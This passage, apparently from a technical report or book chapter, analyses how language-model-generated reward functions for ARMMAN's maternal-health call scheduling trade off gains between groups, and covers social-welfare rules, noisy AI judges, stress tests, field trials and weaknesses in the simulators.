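Simulation data cannot settle how much one group's gain should count against another's loss, so someone has to choose a rule. A program can then apply that rule to simulated results more reliably than a language model can find a compromise by reading the results. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues tested both approaches on commands that favour two groups at once. When a language model chose the reward, the worse-served of the two groups had 5.3% less engagement on average than under the default reward. That group had 2.2% more when a program chose the reward using a stated rule and simulated scores.

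### Why two groups have no single best reward

Suppose the command for the invented population is "prioritise low-income mothers and mothers with low education". Women in A have both low income and low education, women in B only low income, women in C only low education, and women in D neither. The table shows four rewards that a model might write. Each reward starts with a weight of 1 for everyone, and gains are measured in numbers of engaged women.

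| Reward | Who gets the 20 calls | Gain, low income | Gain, low education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 for low income and 1 for low education | 10 in B, 10 in C | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Adds 2 for low income (R2) | 10 in B, 10 in A | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Adds 1 for low education | 20 in C | 0 | 4.0 |
| Adds 3 for women with both traits | 20 in A | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A candidate reward is dominated if another is at least as good for both groups and better for one. The reward for women with both traits is dominated, because a reward that adds a point for each trait gives low-income women 3.0 instead of 2.0 and women with low education the same 2.0. The first reward is dominated even though it serves only women who fit both halves of the command, because calls help those women least. An official who still wants to reach them has a different goal from the one in the command and should say so.

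None of the other three rewards dominates another. Candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. Moving from one reward on the front to another always makes at least one group worse off, so there is no best choice until someone decides how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model's choices fell on very different parts of the Pareto front, sometimes clearly favouring one group over the other, and that many were not on the front at all. When told to favour older people and people with low incomes, for example, the model chose a dominated reward.

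### The Social Choice Language Model

Verma and colleagues' alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, separates writing rewards from choosing one. It writes candidate rewards with the same loop as the Decision-Language Model but keeps all 20. A separate program, the adjudicator, then scores every candidate on each part of the command and combines the scores using a rule the user has picked.

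The parts of a command are called clauses. A clause can be a request to favour a group, to leave the distribution of benefits across some feature unchanged, or to keep total engagement high. The method borrows from social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It treats the clauses as voters and the rewards as candidates.

The adjudicator can score a candidate by simulation. For a clause such as "prioritise low-income mothers", the system first runs the whole writing loop on that clause alone, which produces a yardstick reward. It then simulates the candidate's policy, counts the points that the policy earns under the yardstick, and calculates the relative change from the default policy:

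```
score = (points under candidate − points under default) / points under default
```

The yardstick is itself a generated reward, so it can have any of the faults of other generated rewards. If it favours the wrong income bracket, the adjudicator will prefer candidates that favour the same bracket.

The other way is to show a language model the clause, the candidate's code and its outcome table, and ask it for a rating from 1 to 5. This is faster and needs no yardstick.

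Treating clauses as voters gives a clause about ten women as much weight as a clause about a thousand, though the method lets the user weight clauses differently. Adding up the scores also counts a woman twice if she belongs to both groups. In the table above, R2's two gains add up to 5.0, but only four more women become engaged, because the one in A counts towards both groups.

### Three rules for combining scores

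A rule that turns the scores into one number is called a social welfare function. Verma and colleagues use a family of them, the generalised p-mean. For n clauses with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

```
W = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)
```

The user sets p to 1 or any lower value. At p = 1, W is the ordinary average. Choosing the highest average is the same as choosing the highest sum, so this is the utilitarian rule. As p approaches 0, W becomes the geometric mean, which ranks candidates by the product of their scores. This is the Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash. As p falls towards minus infinity, W becomes the lowest score, which gives the egalitarian rule.

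Suppose three candidates have these scores for two clauses:

| Scores | Utilitarian (sum) | Nash (product) | Egalitarian (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 5 | **65** | 300 | 5 |
| 30 and 25 | 55 | **750** | **25** |
| 20 and 20 | 40 | 400 | 20 |

The utilitarian rule picks (60, 5), while the Nash and egalitarian rules pick (30, 25). No rule picks (20, 20), because (30, 25) gives both groups more. But the Nash and egalitarian rules still rank (20, 20) above (60, 5), despite the smaller total, because (60, 5) leaves one group with almost nothing.

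The lower p is, the more the worse-off group counts. With these scores, the choice switches from (60, 5) to (30, 25) when p falls below about 0.66. The egalitarian rule ranks options only by their lowest score, so it needs a tie-break to choose between (60, 20) and (20, 20).

In the invented population, the rule also affects which reward is chosen. Under the utilitarian rule, R2 ties with the reward that adds a point for each trait, since both sums are 5.0. Under the Nash and egalitarian rules, the reward that adds a point for each trait ranks first. The reward that sends every call to C has a product of zero under the Nash rule, because low-income women gain nothing from it.

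### Zero and negative scores

The formula requires positive scores, but the simulated scores are changes from the default. A candidate scores zero if it leaves a group as it was and below zero if it harms the group. Verma and colleagues do not explain how they handled zero or negative scores.

Negative scores can make the Nash rule choose a candidate that harms both groups over one that helps both. Scores of −10 and −8 have a product of 80, while scores of 10 and 5 have a product of 50.

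An easy repair is to use the ratio to the default instead of the change, so that a gain of 60% becomes 1.60 and a loss of 10% becomes 0.90. This adds 1 to every score, so the utilitarian and egalitarian choices stay the same, but the Nash choice can change. If the scores in the example are percentage gains, the products become 1.60 × 1.05 = 1.68 and 1.30 × 1.25 = 1.625, so the Nash rule now picks (60, 5). The choice changes because one group's gain over the default is twelve times the other's, but their scores are much closer when measured from no engagement at all.

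The Nash and utilitarian rules gave very similar results in the paper's experiments. Using ratios would produce this pattern, because for small changes the product of the ratios is close to 1 plus the sum of the changes, but other explanations are possible. An official who selects "Nash" has not fully specified a rule until someone states what counts as zero.

For clauses about side effects and total engagement, Verma and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. A candidate's score therefore depends on which other candidates are in the pool.

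Suppose an official wants to favour low-income women while keeping total engagement high, and the adjudicator rescales both clauses this way. The default reward produces a gain of 3.0 for low-income women and 5.5 in total, while R2 produces 4.0 for each. With only these two candidates, the default scores 0 and 1, R2 scores 1 and 0, and they tie under the utilitarian rule. Now add the reward that sends all 20 calls to C, which produces no gain for low-income women and 4.0 in total. The default's scores become 0.75 and 1, R2's remain 1 and 0, and the default wins by 1.75 to 1. Both of the others dominate the new candidate, so nobody would choose it, but adding it breaks the tie. Setting the scale before generating any candidates avoids this.

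### How much can errors in the scores cost?

Simulated scores contain errors, so the adjudicator might not pick the reward that is truly best under the chosen rule. Verma and colleagues prove that if every measured score lies between α and 1/α times the true score, for some α between 0 and 1, then the chosen reward's welfare is at least α² times the best available.

The proof uses two properties of the p-mean. It never falls when a score rises, and multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the p-mean by that constant. The measured welfare of the best reward is therefore at least α times its true welfare. The chosen reward has at least that much measured welfare, because the adjudicator chose the reward with the most measured welfare. Its true welfare is at least α times its measured welfare, and so at least α² times the best possible welfare.

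With α = 0.9, the chosen reward keeps at least 81% of the best reward's true welfare. The loss can reach the full 19% when the best reward has a true welfare of 100 and another has 81, but both measure 90. The adjudicator cannot tell them apart and may choose the worse one.

The guarantee may not apply to scores near zero. For example, no positive α fits if a group truly gains 1% but the simulation shows a loss of 1%. Verma and colleagues describe their scores as mostly accurate but give no estimate of α. The proof also assumes that the yardstick rewards match the command, so it does not cover any harm caused when they do not.

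### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 12 commands, each favouring two groups, such as people with high incomes and people with low education. The researchers ran every command on 15 simulated populations, which gave 180 results for each method. Each population had 2,100 people, with 210 calls a week and synthetic call effects.

The researchers defined "low" and "high" as the lowest and highest brackets of each feature and measured how engagement in those brackets changed from the default. They did not use the scores the adjudicator had used, to avoid giving their own method an advantage. The table shows the average changes in per cent, with standard errors.

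| How the reward was chosen | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by the language model | −0.9 ± 1.4 | −7.3 ± 0.7 |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2 ± 1.6 | −5.3 ± 0.8 |
| The same, with advice on reading the tables | 4.3 ± 1.7 | −5.0 ± 0.9 |
| Simulated scores, utilitarian | 21.5 ± 1.8 | 2.2 ± 0.9 |
| Simulated scores, Nash | 20.6 ± 1.8 | 2.1 ± 0.9 |
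| Simulated scores, egalitarian | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 2.1 ± 0.8 |
| Language-model scores, utilitarian | 8.7 ± 1.3 | −6.5 ± 0.6 |
| Language-model scores, Nash | −0.7 ± 1.3 | −9.9 ± 0.7 |
| Language-model scores, egalitarian | 8.2 ± 1.7 | −1.6 ± 0.8 |

All three rules did much better than the Decision-Language Model when they used simulated scores. The differences are many times the standard errors, but the standard errors may be underestimated because the 180 results come from only 12 commands and three closely related datasets.

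The egalitarian rule is meant to protect the worse-served group, but here that group did no better under it than under the utilitarian rule, and the combined gain was about half as large. This may be because the researchers measured only the most extreme bracket. A yardstick reward can favour other brackets too, so the adjudicator may have been protecting a wider group. When the researchers counted the three most extreme brackets, the worse-served group lost 2.0% under the egalitarian rule and 4.4% under the utilitarian rule.

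The adjudicator produced the large fall in the earth mover's distance in the side-effect tests on 18 commands. For each feature the command did not mention, the researchers added a clause to request that its distribution of benefits stay the same. "Unintended shift" in the table is the average distance on those features.

| Method | Change for favoured groups (%) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
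| Decision-Language Model | 6.8 ± 0.9 | 0.302 ± 0.02 |
| The same, asked to avoid side effects | −0.3 ± 0.7 | 0.276 ± 0.02 |
| Social Choice Language Model | 13.1 ± 0.9 | 0.316 ± 0.02 |
| The same, with clauses against side effects | 15.4 ± 0.9 | 0.099 ± 0.01 |

Putting the request in the prompt reduced the unintended shift only slightly, and that reduction could be chance. The adjudicator reduced the shift only when the researchers added the clauses. Without the clauses, it caused as much unintended shift as the Decision-Language Model did.

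This comparison is less fair than the first, because the adjudicator selected rewards using the same distance that the researchers then reported. But it shows that calculating the distance works better than asking a language model to judge it from a table.

The favoured groups gained about two points more after the clauses were added, which is odd because a rule with more goals should normally achieve less of each. The difference may be chance. If it is real, the simulated scores were an imperfect guide to what the researchers measured.

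The trade-off in adding a clause is clearer for total engagement. Under the adjudicator's original choices, total engagement was 5.4% below the default. Adding a clause to maximise the total reduced this loss to 3.9%, but the favoured groups' gain fell from 13.1% to 8.9%. Asking the Decision-Language Model in words to maximise the total reduced its loss only from 6.2% to 5.7%.

### Can a language model judge allocations?

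The results above directly test a language model as judge, because only the source of the scores changed. Under the utilitarian rule, replacing simulation with the model's ratings reduced the combined gain from 21.5% to 8.7% and turned a 2.2% gain for the worse-served group into a 6.5% loss.

Verma and colleagues write that the language-model scorer still beats the methods without an adjudicator, but their detailed results on the ARMMAN data don't fully support this. The scorer did worse than the Decision-Language Model on both measures with the Nash rule, and slightly worse for the worse-served group with the utilitarian rule.

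The rating scale may be part of the problem. Two ratings from 1 to 5 have only nine possible totals, so some of the 20 candidates must tie. The judge also has to compare long columns of numbers, which a program can do exactly.

An auditor can test a judge on pairs where one reward dominates the other, because preferring the dominated reward is a mistake whatever one's values are. For example, the auditor could show the judge the outcome tables for the reward that adds a point for each trait and the reward for women with both traits, then ask again with the order reversed. A judge that fails on such pairs should not decide harder ones, where the answer depends on values.

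### Training a model on a judge's opinions

A judge's errors can also end up in the model that writes the rewards. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Phi-3 Mini, to write rewards for ARMMAN's programme in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. A non-profit could run such a model itself, without sending sensitive data to an outside company.

Training needed examples of better and worse rewards. Human labels would have been expensive, so GPT-4o mini produced them. For each of 190 commands, it wrote 20 candidate rewards, and the researchers simulated the Whittle index policy for each one. They then drew 50 pairs of candidates per command and asked the model ten times which candidate in each pair better served the command. This gave 9,500 labelled pairs.

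Kim and colleagues call these labels noisy for two reasons. Commands such as "prioritize older individuals" are ambiguous, and the judge has to evaluate a reward by the policy it leads to, which requires complex reasoning. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore trusts a label less when the judge's ten answers disagree. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. DPO-PRO first adjusts the share q of votes for an answer:

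```
adjusted share = q ± √( ρ × q × (1 − q) )
```

The sign of the adjustment opposes the trained model's current leaning, and the result stays between 0 and 1. The setting ρ controls the size of the adjustment. With ρ = 0.1, a five-to-five vote moves by 0.16, a nine-to-one vote by 0.09, and a unanimous vote not at all. The method therefore protects against a judge whose votes are inconsistent, but not against one that makes the same mistake in all ten votes.

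Kim and colleagues evaluated the rewards by measuring the points that each policy earned under the human-written reference rewards of Behari and colleagues, and by having GPT-4o mini judge whether the policy's results were better than those of the preferred reward in the dataset. They also repeated the training with added noise equivalent to flipping 30% of the labels.

| Method | Points, original labels | Points, noise added | Wins, original labels | Wins, noise added |
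|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model (no training) | 6,073 | – | 24.8% | – |
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

The Decision-Language Model, which used the much larger Gemini 2.0, did best on both measures. DPO-PRO earned more points than ordinary DPO at every setting, but the win rates were mixed. With ρ = 0.008 and the original labels, DPO-PRO won less often than DPO. The paper reports no standard errors for these figures, so small differences may be due to chance.

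Adding noise raised the points for every trained model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the noise stopped the models from learning accidental patterns in labels that were already unreliable. The win rate has another weakness. The same model labelled the training pairs and decided the wins, so a reward that matched that model's errors would score well.

The paper's example rewards show what such errors might look like. Given a command to favour young and elderly women, the model trained with ordinary DPO also added points for low education and low income. Kim and colleagues present DPO-PRO's reward as more cautious because it leaves out income and uses fewer education levels, but the command did not mention education either. For a command about midday calls, DPO-PRO kept only the slot from 12:30 to 3 pm and dropped the one from 10:30 am to 12:30 pm, which might not seem cautious to women who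 prefer the earlier slot.

As printed, all the example rewards also add their bonuses whether or not the woman is engaged, so a Whittle index policy would ignore the bonuses. The printed code may be simplified, so an auditor would need to see the original.

A trained model writes its reward without running any simulations, so the time this takes does not grow with the population. It saves time by skipping the simulation that produces an outcome table, but an auditor would still have to run that simulation.

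### Keeping the original goal separate

A generated reward usually replaces the default one, along with the programme's original goal of keeping as many women engaged as possible. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) keep the original reward and ask the language model only for a bonus to add to it. Their system separately tracks task utility, which is the total earned under the original reward, and how closely the mix of people served matches what the official asked for.

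In each round, the model proposes a bonus for each feature value, such as low income. An existing planner finds a policy for the combined reward, and the system compares its results with the previous round's. The system then describes the change in words in the next prompt, for instance that utility fell slightly while coverage of the favoured group rose.

The prompt specifies that a bonus applies only when a woman gets a call, unlike a weight on engagement. In the invented population, if discounting is ignored, a bonus b for calling a low-income woman raises A's priority from 0.10 to 0.10 + b. A overtakes D when b exceeds 0.15, and the calls are then the same as under R2. But the bonus would raise A's priority even if calls did nothing for A, which no weight on engagement could do. This helps an official who wants to reach everyone, but it can also direct calls to women who do not benefit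 from them.

Xiong and Tambe simulated 800 mothers, half of them with low incomes, and allowed up to 400 calls a round, a far more generous budget than ARMMAN's. Under the original reward, 22% of the calls went to low-income mothers, and a bonus in their favour raised this to 75%. Utility fell whenever the researchers added a preference. Over five rounds, utility stayed fairly steady with VORTEX but fluctuated with the Decision-Language Model and at one point dropped sharply.

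The paper also proves that the process settles on the Pareto front, but the proof assumes that the planner always finds the best policy and that the verbal feedback points in the right direction on average. A log in the paper casts doubt on the second assumption. The preference was for older mothers, with a target of 50% of calls. The first round reached 53.3%, but the feedback still recommended a larger bonus to reach 50%. The model then proposed the same bonuses again, and utility fell by another 14 points. Since nothing had changed, that fall was probably random variation, but the system would report it to the model as a real effect.

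Xiong and Tambe present it as an advantage that users never have to set a weight between the two goals. However, the prompt includes the 50% target and advises keeping each bonus between −0.02 and 0.02. These numbers also determine how much utility the programme gives up, and an official is unlikely to look for them in the prompt.

### How models' choices compare with people's

The available evidence, none of which involves health programmes, suggests that language models do not share most people's sense of fairness. If they did, leaving the trade-off to them might be acceptable.

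In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. In each question, four pirates divide ten items of treasure. The participant plays one of the pirates and either says whether their share is acceptable or decides whether to swap it with another pirate's. The main models matched the individual person's answer 55% to 67% of the time. Larger and newer models did no better, and models matched people most often on the questions where people agreed with one another.

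The models strongly preferred envy-free divisions, in which nobody would rather have another person's share. People accepted shares that met only a weaker standard about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. Every model accepted swaps that would have benefited both sides in over 80% of cases, while people accepted them in fewer than half. A substantial fraction of people gave up value to help someone else, but most models never did.

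The wording of the question also affected the answers. People judged their share fair 73% of the time when asked if it was acceptable, but only 31% of the time when fairness meant turning down a swap. The same change in wording raised DeepSeek-R1's rate from 25% to 46%. Han and colleagues conclude that the way a question is worded can give a system a standard of fairness that nobody chose.

These questions are about a person's own share, and the standards of fairness tested do not consider need, which is the reason for most commands in ARMMAN's programme. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark closer to the official's task, because the models decide who gets what, but it does not include human allocators. Each of 20 language models assigned tasks to 12 smaller models of varying ability, and each task counted as a benefit to the model that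 received it. Most allocators favoured efficiency and gave most tasks to the strongest recipients.

The benchmark's score multiplies equality by efficiency. Assigning tasks at random scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. A simple rule of giving each task to whoever had received the fewest scored higher than all 20, but so did a rule that pursued efficiency alone and distributed the tasks very unequally. Shi and colleagues had to choose a formula to rank the models, and a different formula would have ranked them differently.

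### Who chooses the rule?

One objection to the Social Choice Language Model is that it lets whoever operates the software choose the welfare function, which is a political rather than technical decision. The operator is deciding, for example, whether a large gain for low-income women justifies a small loss for women with little education. The women affected have no vote, because the "voters" in this method are the clauses of an official's command. A mathematical name such as "Nash" can also make a contested choice look like an expert's finding.

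Every method of choosing a reward weighs one group's gains against another's losses, and a stated rule at least lets other people see and challenge how this is done. The Decision-Language Model also makes this trade-off when it picks a reward, but nobody can say by what standard. Verma and colleagues point out that an adjudicator makes the goals, the selection rule and each candidate's performance explicit. A critic can then argue that the programme should have used the egalitarian rule, and can check which reward that rule would have picked.

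This reply is convincing only if the official discloses more than the rule's name. The chosen reward also depends on how the clauses divide people into groups, what counts as a score of zero, and which candidates the model happened to write. A short table of the candidates on the Pareto front, with each group's gain and the winner under each rule, would show most of this. If the same reward wins under every rule, the choice of rule makes no practical difference. If different rewards win, as with (60, 5) and (30, 25), the people responsible for the programme can debate those two outcomes directly, without knowing what a p-mean is.

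## Does the reward still work when the population changes?

A reward that directs calls to the right women today can stop doing so even if its code stays the same. The code fixes how much each woman's engagement counts, but the calls also depend on who is in the programme, how they respond, how many calls the health workers can make and what the records contain. ARMMAN's field trials suggest that results do not carry over easily from one group of women to the next. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) found that its call scheduling cut the loss of engagement by about 30%. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reported no significant benefit in two later trials with new women, although the reward was the same.

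### Four kinds of change

The same reward can lead to different calls when the population changes, because the change can affect the women's index scores, their weights or how far down the ranking the calls reach.

When the mix of people changes, such as when the programme opens in a new district, each woman keeps her score, but the number of women ahead of her changes.

If women respond differently to calls, the scores change. Calls might work less well where reception is poor or where several people share a phone. The danger is a change that affects one group more than another, since halving every uplift would leave the one-week ranking the same.

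A change in the budget moves the cut-off. In the invented population, R2 and the default reward lead to the same calls when the budget is ten calls. With 40 calls, R2 reaches every low-income woman and nobody else, while the default reward reaches the ten women in B and 30 of the 40 in D.

Errors in the records change the weight a woman receives. Suppose 15 of the 30 women in A have no recorded income, so the code gives them a weight of 1. Their priority drops to 0.10, the lowest of all. A's ten calls all go to the other 15 women, so the total for A stays the same but half its members lose their chance of a call.

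Errors in the other direction do more damage. If the records wrongly list ten women in D as low-income, each has a priority of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. They then rank ahead of everyone in A and receive all ten calls that would have gone to women in A. An outcome table based on recorded income would still show every call going to a low-income woman.

A record can also stay accurate while its meaning changes. An income bracket in rupees covers different people after a few years of inflation. Similarly, "engaged" means listening to one message for more than 30 seconds, but how much of the message that covers depends on its length. Mate and colleagues give an average length of one minute, so 30 seconds is half the message. Behari and colleagues give 115 seconds, so it is about a quarter.

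### Two shifts under R2

R2 triples the weight on low-income women. The table shows what happens under R2 if A's uplift falls from 0.10 to 0.06 or if ten more women join B.

| | Original population | A's uplift falls to 0.06 | B grows to 20 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's priority | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Calls to A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls to B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Calls to D | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Calls to low-income women | 20 | 10 | 20 |
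| Expected gain in engaged people | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

When A's uplift falls, its priority drops below D's 0.25 and the calls return to the default allocation. To move them back to A, the weight on low income would have to exceed 0.25/0.06, or about 4.17, instead of 2.5. The expected gain rises from 4.0 to 5.5 because women in D respond better than women in A. An official who watched only total engagement would therefore see an improvement even though the reward had stopped shifting calls to A.

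When B grows, it gets every call. The calls still go to low-income women, so a check on income alone would find nothing wrong. But A, which still contains 30 of the 50 low-income women, gets none. Raising the weight on low income would not help, because it raises the priorities of A and B equally. The reward would also have to use education.

Growth in B is also easier to notice early than a fall in A's uplift. A keeps all ten calls until its uplift falls below 0.083, then loses them all at once. When B grows, A loses one call for each new member, so an official who checked the calls regularly could see the problem developing.

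### How to stress-test a reward

A stress test keeps the reward's code fixed, changes the population and recomputes the policy each time. It needs a definition of failure that a program can check, and the official should choose that definition before seeing any results. For example, in the population where B has grown, the reward would pass if the requirement were that most calls go to low-income women, but fail if it were that somebody in A gets a call.

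Suppose the official chooses the rule about A. The auditor sets a plausible range for each factor, varies one factor at a time, and records where the command breaks:

| What changes | Value now | A gets no calls when |
|---|---|---|
| A's uplift | 0.10 | it falls below 0.083, a drop of 17% |
| D's uplift | 0.25 | it rises above 0.30, an increase of 20% |
| Number of women in B | 10 | it reaches 20 |
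| Weekly calls | 20 | they fall to 10 |
| Women in D wrongly listed as low-income | 0 | there are 10 |

The auditor then varies several factors together, because small changes can add up. If A's uplift falls and D's rises by the same percentage, the command breaks at just over 9%, about half the change needed if only one of them moved. A still gets some calls if B grows to 13 women or if the budget falls to 13 calls, but it gets none if both happen.

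With many factors, nobody can try every combination, but a search program can look for the smallest change that breaks the command. It needs a common scale to compare changes in different factors. For uplifts, the standard error of each estimate is a good scale, because a 17% drop is more plausible for an uplift estimated from 20 calls than for one estimated from 2,000.

The auditor should report the breaking point as well as the average result, because the average can be an outcome that never occurs. For example, suppose A's uplift is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. A gets ten calls if the uplift is above 0.083 and none if it is below, which averages to 6.7 calls.

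Mate and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind on planners rather than rewards. They simulated a deliberately difficult population over 40 weeks. Some women might drop out for good once they stopped listening, while others missed messages now and then but returned without a call. The researchers varied the proportion of each type. A planner that looked only one week ahead did worse than random calling, while the Whittle index policy did well throughout. An auditor should therefore run the stress test with the planner that the programme will use. The one-week arithmetic here explains why a reward fails, but it could misidentify the point at which it fails.

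### What happened in ARMMAN's field trials

Past trials can help an auditor choose realistic ranges. In 2021, Mate and colleagues tested a system that had to predict the behaviour of women it had no listening history for. The researchers sorted 4,238 women who had enrolled in mid-2020 into 40 clusters by how they listened when they received no calls. They pooled the few records of calls within each cluster, then trained a model to assign new women to clusters from their registration details. The researchers state that this method assumes new women resemble past ones.

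The trial randomly divided the women into three groups of about 7,668. For seven weeks, health workers called an average of 225 women a week in each of two groups, chosen by Whittle index in one and by registration date in the other. The third group, which did not receive these calls, lost 1,944 weeks of engagement compared with its starting level. The Whittle index group lost 622 fewer weeks than the third group, and the registration date group lost 101 fewer. The benefit averaged about 0.08 weeks per woman in the Whittle index group, partly because only a fifth of the women in that group received a call.

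ARMMAN and its partners then repeated the exercise with new women, each time training the system on the previous trial. Verma and colleagues compared the three trials in *Decision-Focused Evaluation*:

| | April 2021 | January 2022 | May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23,003 | 44,000 | 15,000 |
| Calls per week in each group called | 225 | 250 | 175 |
| Average error in predicted probabilities | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.345 |
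| Ranking error | 0.436 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| Ranking error expected from a random order | 0.495 | 0.497 | 0.493 |
| Fewer losses than with no calls | 32% | not significant | not significant |

The researchers calculated the ranking error by taking the 200 women the system ranked highest and comparing their places with a ranking based on how women actually behaved. The error is the average difference in place, as a fraction of the group's size. The system's ranking was better than a random one by almost three standard deviations in 2021, but by only a tenth of a standard deviation in January 2022.

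The May 2022 system predicted women's probabilities most accurately, yet it did worse than the 2021 system. Most of those predictions are for women far from the top of the list, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the right women get calls. To test whether the uplifts still hold, an auditor should check them for women near the cut-off.

More than 80% of the women never received a call, so the researchers had to estimate their responses from those of similar women. Some of the ranking error in this comparison may therefore come from errors in these estimates. The trials also involved different women, training data and budgets, so comparing them cannot show which change mattered most.

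They do suggest how large the changes can be. In January 2022, the 200 highest predicted indices ranged from 0.87 to 1.01. In May they ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, so the predicted value of the best calls fell by about half. Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to the women's behaviour, although the system's training data had changed too. R2 fails after a 17% fall in A's uplift, so a stress test that tried only changes of 10% would miss the failure.

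*Decisions and Deployment*, a 2026 overview by Verma and colleagues, describes another trial, which had a better result. It divided 9,000 women into three equal groups, two of which received 300 calls a week for six weeks. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of engagement. A system that first predicted behaviour and then planned calls, as in 2021, prevented 181 of these losses, or 10%. A newer system prevented 560, or 31%. Its designers trained it to make predictions that lead to good choices of whom to call, even if those predictions are less accurate. The overview leaves out the results of the two 2022 trials, which makes the figure of about 30% look more dependable than it is.

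These trials show that a restless bandit can schedule real calls and that the calls can keep more women listening. Because they all used the default reward, they don't show whether a generated reward would move calls to the group named in a command, or whether that group would benefit. A weight of 3 on low income would probably have moved many calls to low-income women even in January 2022. But with a ranking close to random, the system could not have picked out the low-income women whom a call would help most.

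### What the simulators are built on

The evidence on generated rewards comes from simulators, which have their own data problems. In the two main studies, Behari and colleagues and Verma and colleagues (*Balancing Act*) report using data from January 2022. That date is doubtful for Behari and colleagues, who describe a seven-week study of 7,668 women, a fifth of whom received a call. Their description exactly matches the Whittle index group in the 2021 trial, whereas the January 2022 trial had 44,000 women and lasted five weeks.

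Either source would be a weak basis for estimating how women respond to calls. In January 2022, the health workers made only about 1,250 calls in each group. In the 2021 trial, the system chose whom to call, and in the first week it chose only women who were not engaged. Data collected this way contain little evidence about how a call affects the kinds of women the system passed over.

In Behari and colleagues' simulation, each woman's probabilities also stay fixed. The 200 random seeds vary the training and the chance events, but not the women. The small standard errors therefore don't show how well the rewards would work in a changed population, although the researchers cite expansion into new regions as a reason for wanting flexible rewards.

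In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues kept the real estimates of how women behave without calls. Because real calls were so few, they calculated the synthetic call effects with a formula:

```
chance with a call = chance without a call + effect
effect = a × age + b × income + c × education + random noise
```

They chose three sets of values for a, b and c, which gave three datasets:

| Dataset | a (age) | b (income) | c (education) |
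|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 10 |

The value for income is negative in all three, so calls always work better for poorer women, other things being equal. A command to favour low-income women therefore favours women who are already assumed to respond better. But in the invented population, most low-income women respond worst. *Balancing Act* never tests this case for income in its ARMMAN simulations, though it does for other features, such as low education.

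Some of the values also seem too large. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, as in the paper's fully synthetic data, a value of 10 can add far more than 1 to a probability, and the printed procedure has no step to prevent this. If the researchers capped the results at 1, a call would make many women in those datasets certain to listen, which is far from what the field trials found.

These weaknesses affect every simulated result in the two studies, because the assumed response to a call helps determine who gets one and what it achieves. The results therefore can't predict how much real women would gain or lose. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable, since the assumed responses are the same for both. But the researchers used the same simulator to choose rewards and to grade them, so a reward that benefited from an error in the simulator would get a good grade.

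The three datasets are a small stress test because they change which feature matters most. However, the main published results are averages over all three, which could hide a failure in one.

### Policies that allow for uncertain responses

Instead of relying on one estimate of each woman's response, a planner can allow for a range. Killian, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Restless and Uncertain*, developed a method for restless bandits in which each probability may lie anywhere within a stated interval. They measure a policy by its regret, which is the reward it loses because the planner did not know the true probabilities:

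```
regret(π, ω) = G(best policy for ω, ω) − G(π, ω)
```

Here π is the policy, ω is one possible set of probabilities, and G is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all values of ω.

Suppose A's uplift could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.14, and everything else in the invented population is certain. Under R2, B gets ten calls whatever A's uplift is, and the planner must divide the other ten between A and D.

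| Calls to A | Calls to D | Points if A's uplift is 0.06 | Points if A's uplift is 0.14 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.80 | 13.20 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 3 | 11.01 | 12.69 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 10 | 11.50 | 11.50 | 1.70 |

Giving seven calls to A and three to D minimises the maximum regret. A planner that maximised worst-case points would instead give all ten to D, because calls to D earn the same points whatever A's uplift is. Killian and colleagues avoid that rule because it leads to overly conservative policies. In this example, A would get no calls merely because its response is uncertain.

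The method finds its policy through a simulated game. One learning program looks for a policy that does well against the sets of probabilities found so far. An opponent, which the paper calls "nature", looks for probabilities that make the regret as large as possible. Each adds its answer to a list, and the process repeats. In theory, the game converges on the best policy if both sides always find their best answers, but neural networks may only approximate them. An auditor could stress-test the command by having the same kind of opponent search for changes that break it.

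The guarantee covers only responses within the stated intervals, not new members, a smaller budget or wrong records. It limits the loss of reward but does not ensure that any particular group will get calls. It also takes the reward as given, so if a model had mistakenly put a large weight on Gujarati speakers, a robust policy would still follow that weight. DPO-PRO, the training method for models that write rewards, handles noisy preference labels but not changed responses.

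Other researchers are trying to build planners that work for new populations without retraining. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma and colleagues mention a "foundation model" for restless bandits that grew out of the ARMMAN project, and Behari and colleagues built their planner on that work. Such a model could save time when a programme expands, but the model would still maximise whatever reward it was given. Under R2, with 20 women in B, even a perfect planner would give A no calls.

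## What must be settled before the reward is put to use?

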